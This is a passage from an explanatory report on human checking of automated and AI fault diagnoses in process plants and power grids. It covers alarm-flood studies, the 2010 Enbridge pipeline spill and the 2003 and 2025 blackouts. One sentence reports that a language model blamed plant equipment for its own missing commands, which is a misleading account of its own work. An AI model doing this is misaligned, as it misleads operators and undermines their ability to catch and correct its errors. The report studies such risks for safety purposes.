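This makes one of Ung's proposals risky. She suggests that AI could group alarms, delay those that are not urgent and move the alarm list out of the operator's main line of sight. Operators could still retrieve hidden alarms and override the AI. This would probably help during an alarm flood if the diagnosis is correct, but if it is wrong, the AI could hide the readings that would expose the error, and an operator who believes the diagnosis has no reason to look for them. In the first experiment, eye tracking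 showed that participants with the tool spent a smaller share of their time looking at the alarm table. Ung counts this as a benefit, and it was one when the tool was right.

Approval also takes time. If an AI proposes a change every two minutes and a proper check takes five minutes, the operator can check at most two of every five proposals. They have to approve the rest without checking them or let them pile up. The check also has to fit within the process safety time.

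Operators must also be free to refuse the AI's advice. They should not need a manager's permission or expect blame if the AI turns out to have been right. Asking permission by phone, as operators did at Yokkaichi, may be harmless on a slow column but could use up the time left on a faster process. Operators also need a safe fallback.

Even under these conditions, operators can fail to catch a wrong diagnosis. Ung's participants had separate readings on their screens and could choose their own corrective action. When the diagnosis was wrong, they acted after two to three minutes on average, while alarms continued for about eight minutes in one scenario and 15 in the other, so they may well have had time for another check. Many of them lacked the knowledge to interpret the readings, and some perhaps saw no need to look. A company that relies on human approval should therefore test its own operators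 with wrong recommendations on a simulator and count how many they catch. Logs from the control system could also help show whether operators check a diagnosis. Amazu and colleagues investigated whether records such as the displays an operator opens can predict a successful response to an alarm. An operator who approves a diagnosis without opening any display of the affected unit has probably not checked it.

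### Tested remedies

Several remedies try to reduce the alarm flood. Ung describes an experiment in which 11 qualified operators of a simulated ethylene plant had a lower workload and lost less material when they had smarter alarm management and automation. In another, eight nuclear operators had better situation awareness when software reduced the number of alarms. At the formaldehyde plant, Amazu and colleagues found that participants with unsorted alarms responded more slowly and had to guess which alarm mattered. A system that warned operators of alarms before they sounded supported their diagnosis but did not make it more accurate.

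These results are encouraging, but the experiments did not test what happens when the software hides an important alarm or names the wrong cause. Fewer alarms should still help, because they leave the operator more time to check a diagnosis.

Warnings and confidence scores are popular remedies that are easy to add. Ung's participants had both, along with the button that highlighted related alarms, and 17 of 20 still took the wrong action. These measures are therefore not enough, though they may have helped somewhat, since there was no group without them for comparison. A confidence score helps only if it is lower when the AI is wrong, and a model may give a wrong diagnosis with high confidence when the fault is unfamiliar.

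Training that exposes operators to an aid's failures has better support. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained people to manage faults in a simulated process with a diagnostic aid. Those who experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. Ung recommends similar training that mixes correct and incorrect AI diagnoses, but did not test it.

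Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs such as asking users to decide before seeing the AI's answer. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did, but users disliked the most effective ones. The task was choosing food ingredients, so the result may not carry over to an alarm flood, where even a short delay could be dangerous. On a slow process, the delay from asking operators for a diagnosis first would matter little, and it would give them some of the practice that the tool otherwise takes away.

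## The 2010 Enbridge pipeline spill in Michigan

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst near Marshall, Michigan. Leak-detection software raised an alarm within five minutes, but control room staff decided the cause was harmless. The next morning they restarted the line twice and pumped most of the spilled oil out through the break. The software was a conventional computational model of the pipeline, not AI. The accident is still relevant to AI advice because the operators' decisions about the pumps depended on somebody's interpretation of a computer's output.

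Enbridge's professionals kept to a wrong diagnosis for 17 hours, over three shifts, whereas Ung's students acted on theirs within minutes, in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the events in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

### What the software calculated

Line 6B ran 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario, and operators controlled it from Edmonton, Alberta. The leak-detection software took live pressures, flows, temperatures and densities from the line, calculated what the flow and pressure should be, and compared the result with the flow meters. In simplified form, it looked for

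missing oil = oil pumped in − oil delivered − increase in oil held in the pipe.

If the missing volume passed a threshold, an alarm sounded. A "5-minute" alarm meant a large leak, while "20-minute" and "2-hour" alarms meant smaller ones.

The calculation assumes that the pipe is full of liquid. Where the pressure falls low enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and forms a gap in the liquid, which pipeline engineers call column separation. This usually happens at high points and is harmless in itself. When pumping resumes, the oil has to fill the gap first. Until it does, the pressure beyond the gap stays low and less oil comes out of the pipe than goes in.

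A burst pipe produces the same readings as column separation, because escaping oil lowers the pressure and less oil arrives than the pumps send. Any large loss of oil also leaves a void in the line, which the software could report as column separation. Such a report was therefore not evidence against a leak.

### Seventeen hours

| Time (Michigan) | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 5:58 pm | The pipe bursts during a planned shutdown |
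| By 6:03 pm | The software raises a 5-minute leak alarm |
| 6:05 pm | The leak-detection analyst attributes it to column separation |
| 9:25 pm | A resident calls 911 about a strong smell |
| Monday, 4:04 to 5:03 am | Operators run the line for the first time |
| 7:20 to 7:52 am | Operators run it again |
| 10:16 am | A manager decides against sending someone to look |
| 11:17 am | A gas-utility worker reports oil in a creek |
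| 11:18 am | Operators close the valves on either side of the break |

The pipe burst at a confusing time, while an operator was stopping the pumps one after another, which disturbs the pressure even without a leak. The Marshall pumping station tripped within seconds of his command to stop it. Operators passed leak alarms to an analyst to interpret, and the analyst on this shift had 18 months in the job and no earlier experience of running pipelines. He attributed the alarm to column separation, a pocket of vapor in the oil. Two operators later told investigators that they stopped worrying when the alarm cleared. But leak alarms always cleared after a shutdown, because the software compares flows and the oil had stopped flowing.

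The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night. When the next shift arrived at about 8 pm, nobody told the new operator about the alarms. He knew that the Niles pumping station, upstream of Marshall, was out of service for an inspection, so he expected a difficult start and low pressures.

Eight minutes after the operator started the line, the leak alarm returned. The analyst on this shift, who had worked as an operator for 20 years, also diagnosed column separation. After the call, the analyst realised that the software was set up incorrectly for the closed valves at Niles, which gave him another reason to distrust it. The operator reported that after ten minutes of pumping, the pressure beyond Marshall was below 1 psi. It had been 486 psi just before the rupture. The analyst and a shift lead told the operator to continue, and he started a larger pump.

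In transcripts published by The Tyee (2012), he wondered whether the line had drained, "or else I'm leaking", and the other speaker replied that "either way it'll be fun". A few minutes later, a shift lead told him to stop.

At 6:35 am, a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, who thought they could either treat the alarms as a sign of a leak or attribute them to column separation and try again. The shift lead asked the analyst whether the alarm was valid. The analyst called it "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation.

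That answer contained the decisive mistake. Calling the alarm "false" meant that there was no leak, but an alarm from unreliable software can't settle whether there is one. Under his own flowchart, the analyst should have reported only that the software was unreliable and left the decision about starting the line to the operator. His reasoning was also circular, since he dismissed the evidence of a leak by assuming the void had a harmless cause. The supervisor accepted the answer and advised another attempt.

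The operator at the Sarnia terminal could hardly believe that they were going to start the line again. He later said that he had suggested a leak that morning and the analyst had dismissed the idea. The second run set off more alarms, and the pressure never rose above 4 psi. Afterward, the Edmonton operator said that something felt wrong.

His replacement looked through the earlier records, saw the sudden pressure drop at Marshall and told a shift lead. Another shift lead then asked Enbridge's Chicago regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. Residents had been calling 911 since the previous evening, but firefighters had searched for natural gas, found none and left, and nobody had told Enbridge. The manager wasn't convinced there was a rupture, because nobody had phoned the company and he thought anyone nearby would smell it. He was willing to let the control room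 start the line a third time.

### The cost of the restarts

The NTSB gives the total spill as 843,444 US gallons, or about 3.2 million litres. Operators pumped 683,436 gallons of it, 81 per cent, into the broken line during the two restarts. Without the restarts, about 160,000 gallons would have escaped.

The total is Enbridge's estimate and may be too low. Michigan Public (2012) reported that crews had removed more than a million gallons from the creek and the river, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The NTSB cites an agency figure of 1.2 million gallons recovered by April 2012. If 1.2 million gallons had spilled, the restarts would account for about 57 per cent of the spill.

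Nobody died, but a state health study identified 320 people and 11 workers with symptoms, most commonly headaches, nausea and breathing problems. Six households left because of the smell, and health officials later advised about 50 households to evacuate because of benzene in the air.

Closing the valves took a minute once control room staff knew about the break, but oil had already escaped. It flowed down a creek into the Kalamazoo River, where the heavier part sank and mixed with the sediment. The clean-up covered about 38 miles of river. In spring 2011, after months of dredging, moderate to heavy contamination still covered more than 200 acres of the river bottom. Authorities reopened most of the affected water for recreation in June 2012. Enbridge put the cost of the response at about $767 million by October 2011, and the Associated Press (2012) described the spill as the most expensive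 on land in US history.

### What could have exposed the mistake

Several facts available in the control room did not fit column separation. An elevation profile would have shown the operators that the ground around Marshall is nearly flat, with a highest rise of about 100 feet before the next station. Their alarm history showed only three alarms attributed to column separation on Line 6B in the previous year, none near Marshall. By Enbridge's figures, the crude in the line that evening had a vapour pressure below atmospheric, so a vapour gap would have needed a partial vacuum inside the pipe.

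The volumes were stronger evidence. Towards the end of the first restart, the operator put the inflow at about 396,000 gallons an hour, while Sarnia had received 71,062 gallons. If the rate had been steady for the full 59 minutes, then

389,000 − 71,000 = 318,000 gallons

were missing, or 82 per cent of what had gone in. A shift lead had estimated that filling the gap would take about 20 minutes, which at that rate corresponds to 132,000 gallons. The missing oil was well over twice the volume of the gap it was supposed to be filling.

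The staff stopped pumping because they noticed the shortfall, but they concluded that the column separation was severe, not that their explanation was wrong. Without a maximum size, the gap could explain any amount of missing oil. Before the restart, they could have agreed how much oil the gap might hold and treated any larger shortfall as a leak.

The simplest way to check for a leak was to send someone to look. Enbridge had a maintenance shop in Marshall, and an employee there confirmed the spill 24 minutes after the utility worker's call. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room had tried to get information from the Marshall area. Control room staff had taken the lack of calls as a sign that the pipe was intact.

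In one respect, their assumption was reasonable. Column separation was common across Enbridge's network, and few of the staff had ever experienced a rupture. But the two possible mistakes had very different costs. Enbridge put its lost revenue from the accident at $13.2 million, and the line was out of service for about nine weeks, so a day's delay cost roughly $210,000. Even if the chance of a rupture had been only one in 1,000, the expected clean-up cost would have been

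0.001 × $767 million ≈ $770,000,

more than three days' revenue. This overstates the cost of restarting, because part of the bill was for oil that had already escaped. But the check would have taken less than an hour.

### The rules that required a shutdown

Enbridge had a rule against this mistake, adopted after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota. Operators in the same control room had attributed signs of that rupture to column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The spill reached 1.7 million gallons. The new rule, which staff called the 10-minute rule, required operators to shut down and isolate the line if they could not explain abnormal pressures or flows within ten minutes.

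This wording is weak because a plausible explanation makes the rule seem not to apply. But by 2010, Enbridge also had a procedure for suspected column separation. If the operators could not restore the column within ten minutes, they had to stop the line and close its valves, and the shift lead had to have field staff check for a leak. A supervisor could permit a restart only after these steps. Under another procedure, operators had to treat a difference of more than 10 per cent between the oil pumped in and the oil received as a confirmed leak.

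The signals at the moment of the rupture should also have prompted an emergency response. A sudden pressure drop, the automatic stop at Marshall and the leak alarm were all on Enbridge's list of leak triggers, and Enbridge required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to the field when three triggers occurred. The line was already shutting down, but nobody made the calls.

During the first restart, a shift lead used a draft procedure that Enbridge had circulated for comment but not approved. Under the draft, the ten-minute limit began only after the estimated time for filling the gap had passed. That estimate was 20 minutes, so even the draft required stopping the run after about half an hour, but the run lasted almost twice that long.

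If the operators had stopped after 20 minutes and waited for a field check, they would have pumped about 132,000 gallons into the line at the later flow rate. The total spill would have been around 290,000 gallons, roughly a third of the actual amount. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. The NTSB concluded that the control room's culture had come to accept this. Canada's National Energy Board reported that Enbridge had not followed its approved procedures.

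### The Board's findings and automation bias

The NTSB attributed the rupture to corrosion and fatigue cracks under a protective coating that had come loose, not to the software or the interpretation of its output. A 2005 inspection had detected the crack that later failed, which was over four feet long. Enbridge calculated that the pipe was strong enough and did not dig it up. The calculation left out the inspection tool's margin of error and used a wall thickness 14 per cent above the nominal value.

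Here, too, an expert misread instrument data. A junior analyst at the inspection contractor had classified the defect as a cluster of small cracks, but a supervisor reclassified it as a single crack. Enbridge's rules would probably have required an excavation if the original classification had stood.

The NTSB found that operators practised responding to leaks mainly in yearly simulator exercises, which did not include the leak-detection alarms. Shift leads, analysts and supervisors did not have to demonstrate continued competence. The NTSB also found that the analyst had become the team's de facto leader, although his job was only to assess the alarm. It compared this to a 1990 runway collision in Detroit, where a captain who had just returned from a long absence let his first officer navigate in poor visibility. The first officer unknowingly guided the aircraft onto an active runway.

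The Board doesn't use the term "automation bias" in its analysis of the control room or in its findings. Later commentators applied that label to the spill. The Board does mention confirmation bias, but applies it to the firefighters and 911 staff.

Over-reliance on an expert describes most of this case better than automation bias does, because the automated alarm was correct and the staff discounted it in favour of a colleague's opinion. The NTSB found that they gave his interpretation more weight than reliable signs of a leak, such as zero pressure. Their relief when the first alarm cleared is closer to automation bias, and so is the analysts' readiness to accept an indication of column separation.

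### What carries over to AI advice

An AI that diagnoses faults from patterns of readings will have the same difficulty whenever a harmless fault and a dangerous one look alike. It would be most useful if it named both and suggested a check to distinguish them. If it shows only the most likely cause, operators get the equivalent of "false" when the correct answer is "unclear". After the accident, Enbridge told analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid. This stops them from proposing causes and remedies, but it doesn't give them a way to report that they can't tell.

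An AI assistant could easily take over the analyst's role. Enbridge's operators had access to some of the leak-detection displays, but an operator and a shift lead said they had no training in the software, so they had little basis for challenging the analyst. The analyst also recommended more pumping power, which was sensible for a vapour gap but disastrous for a rupture. The language models in Alhazmi's simulation likewise returned both a diagnosis and an action, so one mistake could affect both.

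The harmless explanation, column separation, was persuasive because it accounted for each new warning, including the low pressure, the missing oil and the further alarms. Language models can also produce this kind of explanation, as GLM-5.2 did when it blamed the Korean air-handling plant for the model's own missing commands. Under a rule like Enbridge's from 1991, an assistant that always has an explanation could talk operators out of every shutdown.

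The accident differs from a possible AI failure in other ways. The software detected the rupture, so the case does not show how often an AI would give a wrong diagnosis. Enbridge's engineers also knew that vapour in the line made the software's calculation unreliable, but the staff drew the wrong conclusion from this. The makers of a learned model may not be able to state its limits as clearly.

An AI might also have avoided some of the human failures. With access to the alarm log, it would not have lost track of the first alarm at the shift change, and it could have compared the elevation profile, the alarm history and the missing volume in seconds. But it would have had to check these records, and the models at the Korean plant rarely searched the operating journal.

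## The blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Spain and Portugal

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. The staff received no alarms and did not realise the software had failed. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power that afternoon. On 28 April 2025, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds.

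Neither blackout was an AI failure. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) lists four groups of causes in Ohio: inadequate understanding of the grid, awareness of its condition, tree trimming, and diagnostic support from the regional coordinator. For 2025, the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from a panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists problems with voltage control, generator settings and manually switched equipment. The two cases are still a good guide to AI errors on a grid because they show how widely the time to respond can vary. Operators had about an hour to prevent the 2003 collapse, but only seconds once the 2025 collapse had begun.

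### How one lost line overloads the next

Electricity flows along every available path and divides between them according to their impedance, or how strongly each one opposes the current. When a line trips, its share of the current moves almost instantly to the remaining lines, which heat up, expand and sag. If one sags too close to a tree, current jumps to the ground and protective relays disconnect the line. The Task Force notes that a line can go from 60 °C on a breezy summer morning to 100 °C later that day in hot, still air.

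Suppose three identical lines supply a city that uses 1,200 megawatts (MW). Each line can safely carry 500 MW, and for simplicity the voltage stays constant. The heat produced in a line rises with the square of the current.

| Lines in service | Load on each | Heat produced in each, compared with the start | Demand to cut to get back within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 MW | 1 | none |
| 2 | 600 MW | 2.25 times | 200 MW |
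| 1 | 1,200 MW | 9 times | 700 MW |

With two lines left, the metal heats up gradually, so operators have time to save the city's supply by disconnecting customers who use 200 MW (load shedding). If they wait until the second line trips, they have to disconnect 700 MW, probably within seconds, because relays can mistake such a heavy load for a short circuit.

The city was at risk even with all three lines working, because losing any one of them would overload the other two. Grid operators try to avoid this by following the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single line or generator. The three lines in the example satisfy the rule only while the city uses no more than 1,000 MW.

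On a real grid, operators need software to check the rule. A state estimator computes the grid's current condition from incomplete measurements, and contingency analysis software calculates what would happen if each line or generator failed. Both need a correct list of the lines in service. If one line in the example has already tripped but is still on the list, the software predicts that losing a second would leave two lines carrying 600 MW each, when the one remaining line would actually have to carry all 1,200 MW.

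### The disabled state estimator

Software of this kind failed first in 2003. The state estimator belonged to the Midwest ISO (MISO), FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, which oversaw grid security across several companies' areas.

| Time on 14 August 2003 (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 pm | MISO's state estimator produces a result with too large an error |
| 1:31 pm | A 597 MW generator near Cleveland trips |
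| 2:14 pm | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails |
| 3:05 pm | A first major line touches a tree and trips |
| 3:32 pm | A second major line touches a tree and trips |
| 3:41 pm | A third major line touches a tree and trips for good |
| 3:42 pm | A FirstEnergy operator reports the computer problem to IT staff |
| 4:05:57 pm | The Sammis-Star line trips on overload |
| 4:13 pm | The cascade is over |

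The estimator's first bad result occurred because its model still listed an out-of-service line as working. An analyst corrected this and had good results by 1:07 pm. But while looking for the problem, he had switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on.

Staff discovered this at about 2:40 pm. By then another line, in southern Ohio, had tripped, but the model did not reflect this, and the estimator failed again. An engineer suspected that line was out, but a MISO operator mistakenly told him it was in service, and he spent 20 minutes trying to make the inaccurate model work. The estimator produced a good result at 3:41 pm and was fully back in automatic operation at 4:04 pm, two minutes before the cascade began.

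The line in southern Ohio had no significant effect on the power flows around Cleveland, but it kept the estimator from working, so MISO could not warn FirstEnergy how vulnerable its grid had become. FirstEnergy had its own contingency-analysis software, which was probably running, but nobody consulted it that afternoon.

MISO's staff could see that the estimator had a problem, because the estimator compares its solution with the measurements and reports an error when the two match poorly. FirstEnergy's alarm software had no such check.

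### Why silence looked like a healthy grid

Operators usually take silence from an alarm system to mean that nothing important has changed. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an event shortly after 2:14 pm. New data piled up behind that event until the software's memory buffers overflowed. No alarms sounded, and none appeared on the screens or in the printed log.

Most of the control system kept working, collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. The operators could have found the tripped lines by checking their displays one by one, but they had no reason to do so because they did not know that the alarms were missing.

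When the main server failed at 2:41 pm, the system moved its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading, which could look like readings from a very steady grid.

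Automatic pages alerted the IT staff to the server failures, but the staff did not tell the operators. At 3:08 pm they restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving again.

A long silence should have been suspicious. Suppose a control room normally gets an alarm every ten minutes on average, at random times. The probability of a whole hour without one is then

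e^(−60/10) = e^(−6) ≈ 0.0025,

or about one in 400. On a hot afternoon with low voltages, a software fault would be a far more likely explanation. People are poor at noticing something that fails to happen, though, so a better safeguard is a test alarm every minute and a separate timer that sounds if the test does not arrive. According to the Task Force, FirstEnergy's system had nothing to warn operators that the alarms had failed.

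### The calls that operators discounted

The operators still received information that did not depend on their own computers, because other people kept phoning them. At 2:32 pm the neighbouring company AEP called about a major line the two companies shared, which had tripped briefly and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 3:19 pm with confirmation from equipment at its end, and the operator replied that he saw no problem because he had received no alarms. A minute later, AEP decided to treat its reading as a fluke.

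At around 3:35 pm, two power stations and another FirstEnergy control centre reported disturbances. The operators began to suspect a problem, but they thought it was on another company's grid. MISO phoned at 3:36 pm about a likely overload. The Perry nuclear plant called again at 3:42 pm, and at 3:46 pm its operator warned that the plant was close to tripping.

A tree-trimming crew working near the second line saw it touch a tree but mistakenly reported a different line nearby. The operator sensibly checked the line the crew had named, saw power flowing through it and became more confused.

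Any one call could have been mistaken or reflected a problem elsewhere, but together they were strong evidence because they came from several organisations with separate instruments. The operators rarely told one another about the calls. Two of the desks were in rooms across a hall, each operator kept a handwritten log, and the control room had no wall map of the grid on which the tripped lines might have stood out.

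As at Enbridge, staff at FirstEnergy made the mistake of dismissing some signals because another was missing. Enbridge's staff had received no phone calls from the public, while FirstEnergy's operators received calls but discounted them because they saw no alarms on screens that could no longer show any. An operator who relies on an AI summary of the grid could make the same mistake if the summary stopped updating or the model left out a tripped line.

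### When shedding load could still have worked

The first three major lines tripped while carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency limits. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space that was supposed to stay clear below the lines, and each contact caused a short circuit. The software failures kept people from responding to the sequence of outages that the trees started.

After the first line tripped at 3:05 pm, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule. Industry standards gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to restore compliance, but the second line tripped after 26. Even operators who knew about the first trip and met the deadline might have been too late to prevent the second.

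AEP did see the third line overloading and asked PJM, another regional coordinator, to arrange a 350 MW cut in power trades across the area. Such a cut usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, but the line tripped within ten minutes. The cut would have achieved little even with more time, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. The Task Force concluded that only substantial load shedding around Cleveland could have relieved the line.

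The Task Force simulated the effect of cutting demand by 500 and 1,000 MW before 3:41 pm. The cuts might not have saved the third line, which a tree had already damaged, but they would have kept the Sammis-Star line, which failed later, in service. After the third line failed, its power moved to smaller lines, which overheated and sagged into objects below. Sixteen of these lines eventually failed. As they did, the cut needed to keep Sammis-Star in service grew, reaching 1,500 MW just before 4:05:57 pm.

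That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand at 3 pm, and about a fortieth of the 61,800 MW that the blackout eventually cut off. Shedding that load in time would still have been hard, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control and planned to send staff to operate many of the switches. Its emergency plans also dealt mainly with shortages of power, not overloaded lines. A company that relies on people to shed load needs a tested control for doing so and operators who know when to use it.

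### The last seven minutes

Unlike the first three lines, Sammis-Star did not touch a tree. Its relay measured apparent impedance, which is voltage divided by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the relay disconnects the line if the ratio falls too low. The simulations put the voltage at 90.8 per cent of normal and the current at 120 per cent of the line's rating just before it tripped. The ratio had therefore fallen to

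0.908 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.76

of its value at full rated current and normal voltage. Much of the extra current was also of a kind that pushes the reading closer to that of a fault. The relay worked as its designers intended, but it could not distinguish a heavy load from a distant short circuit.

PJM had phoned nine minutes earlier to warn that Sammis-Star was above its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm this. FirstEnergy's emergency limit for the line was 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076. Even if every measurement and program had worked, a load of 1,200 would have been an emergency at PJM but acceptable at FirstEnergy.

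The Task Force considers the trip at 4:05:57 pm the last point at which anyone could have averted the cascade. Over the next five minutes, relays with similar settings tripped another 13 important lines. The relays spread the blackout, though they did not cause it. Without them, the lines might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something, which might have given operators enough time to recognise the problem and shed load.

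From 4:10:36 pm the collapse was much too fast for people to respond. The last transmission paths into Cleveland and Detroit from the south and west had been lost, so power surged around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan reached 3,700 MW, and little more than a second later 2,100 MW was flowing the other way. The north-eastern grid split into separate islands, many of which generated too little power to meet their demand. By 4:13 pm, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

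FirstEnergy's area did have automatic load shedding that responded to a fall in the frequency of the alternating current. But frequency stays close to normal as long as an area remains connected to a large grid, even if the lines supplying it are badly overloaded, so the equipment did nothing until Cleveland was breaking away. It then cut about 1,750 MW of load. A smaller cut almost five minutes earlier could have prevented the blackout.

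Disconnection also limited the damage. Most of New England separated from the failing area and kept its power because it had enough generation to supply itself. The outage stopped spreading to the south and west because the lines into the north-east had tripped and could no longer carry the disturbance.

### Rising voltage in Spain

The 2025 blackout began with almost the opposite condition. Spain's lines were lightly loaded, and the voltage was too high.

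Part of the current in an alternating-current grid carries energy back and forth without delivering it to anyone. Engineers call this reactive power. A surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, so generators or coils called shunt reactors have to absorb it.

Voltages in Spain began to vary noticeably at 10:30 am. In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the European grid, and the Spanish and French operators calmed these oscillations with an agreed procedure. The procedure also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dropped during the oscillations. At 12:32 pm, only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to connect the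 rest by hand, and the voltage rose too quickly for them to do so.

Many wind and solar plants could not compensate, because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a solar plant that absorbs one unit of reactive power for every 10 MW it produces would absorb 20 units at 200 MW but only 5 at 50 MW, even if the voltage were already too high. ENTSO-E found that some of these plants changed their output so abruptly after a new setpoint that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching large equipment on or off.

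Spain also allowed the voltage on its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which generators disconnect to protect themselves. Portugal's limit was 420. Each disconnection removed a generator that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

| Time on 28 April 2025 (Spain) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 pm | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
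| 12:33:16 pm | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 pm | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 pm | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 pm | All alternating-current links to France and Morocco are open |

The three groups add up to about 2,000 MW, or 8 per cent of the 25,638 MW that Spain lost in total, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Portugal lost another 5,900 MW. Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Load shedding disconnects customers when generation falls short, which helps the frequency recover. But it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

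The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the blackout set off a dispute about Spain's reliance on renewable energy, though the government and some experts reject the idea that renewables were to blame. The panel's findings don't fully support either side. Many renewable plants did not respond to changes in voltage, but the rules required them to keep reactive power in a fixed proportion to active power. Some conventional generators that were supposed to help control the voltage absorbed less reactive power than required.

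### An hour compared with 24 seconds

Operators in Ohio had 60 minutes between the first major line trip and the loss of the Sammis-Star line. In Spain, 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the separation from France. If an operator needs ten minutes to respond (two to notice a problem, five to diagnose it and three to act), that is a sixth of the time available in Ohio and 25 times the time available in Spain.

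The difference in time is smaller if it is measured from an earlier point. Spain's operators had watched the voltage vary for two hours and were using reactors to control it until 12:32 pm. They could have kept more in reserve if they had known what was coming, but the voltage was within its limits and they had just needed to disconnect reactors to raise it. FirstEnergy's operators needed only to learn that lines had already tripped, whereas Spain's would have had to predict a kind of collapse that had never happened in Europe.

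### Restarting a dead grid

Operators cannot restore a collapsed grid by reversing the last command, because most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A few stations, often hydroelectric, can start without outside power, which is called a black start. Each one energises a nearby line, supplies some customers and helps other stations to start, forming a small island of powered grid. Operators have to add customers in small steps, because too much demand at once would lower the frequency and black out the island again.

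They then match the voltage, frequency and timing of the islands' alternating currents before joining the islands. A bad match can damage generators. During the 2003 cascade, automatic equipment reconnected a line in Michigan when its two sides were 70 degrees out of step, about a fifth of a cycle. The Task Force found no evidence of harm.

Hydroelectric plants and working links to France and Morocco helped restore power in Spain and Portugal, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice by ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency. Even so, some initial black starts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest. Spain had eight electrical islands running by 3:30 pm. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 am and Spain's at 4 am, about 15 and a half hours after a collapse that took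 about 90 seconds.

After the 2003 blackout, some areas had power again within two hours, but parts of the United States waited four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada lost a net 18.9 million hours of work.

Most of the equipment survived because relays disconnected generators before the swings could wreck them, so operators could restore both grids in hours or days instead of waiting for new transformers. Estimates put the number of deaths from the 2003 blackout at almost 100. In 2025, at least seven people in Spain and one in Portugal may have died from causes related to the outage, such as candle fires and generator fumes.

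### Which errors an operator can catch

Operators have a good chance of catching an error in their picture of the grid if the grid is still stable and they have evidence from another source. FirstEnergy's missing alarms were an error of this kind, and an AI tool that wrongly showed all lines in service would be another. A call from a neighbouring control room or a reading direct from the circuit breaker could expose the tool's error. The operator would also need permission to shed load and equipment that can do it quickly, because learning of the overload at 4 pm would have been of little use if a crew had to drive out to open the switches.

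People can also correct a loss of margin, but only before the next failure. In the three-line example, an operator who sees that the city's demand has passed 1,000 MW can start another generator close to the city. If an AI wrongly calculates that the lines can withstand a failure, operators will see no sign of the error until a line trips. A second calculation with separate software and data would therefore be a better check than an operator looking at the screen.

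Only automatic equipment can respond fast enough to a short circuit, which relays can clear in less than a tenth of a second, or to a voltage rise like Spain's once generators have begun to disconnect. If an AI directly controlling many generators sent them all a wrong setpoint at once, an operator would probably see the result only after the first trips, so fixed limits on how far and how fast each generator may change its output would have to stop or slow the command.

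But automatic protection has to measure the right quantity. In Ohio, load shedding that responded to frequency came too late for the overloaded lines. The Task Force believes that automatic shedding triggered by low voltage might have prevented the overloads that spread the 2003 cascade. In Spain, load shedding also responded to frequency, but the voltage was too high, and disconnecting more customers would not have corrected it. ENTSO-E recommends that generators adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes, and that automatic defence plans cover fast changes in voltage as well as frequency.

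## Machine learning in power-grid control rooms

Grid operators now use machine learning for some of the tasks that failed in 2003, such as tracking alarms and outages. By 2026, machine-learning models forecast battery charge and some of the demand in Texas, and language models help staff in California review planned outages. Alarm assistants are being tested. Software that recommends which lines to switch or which customers to disconnect is still mostly in research. None of these tools opens a circuit breaker by itself, so their errors affect the grid through a schedule or a person's decision.

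### What grid operators use

ERCOT runs the grid that carries 90 per cent of the Texas load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools that its staff can consult. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week by the hour.

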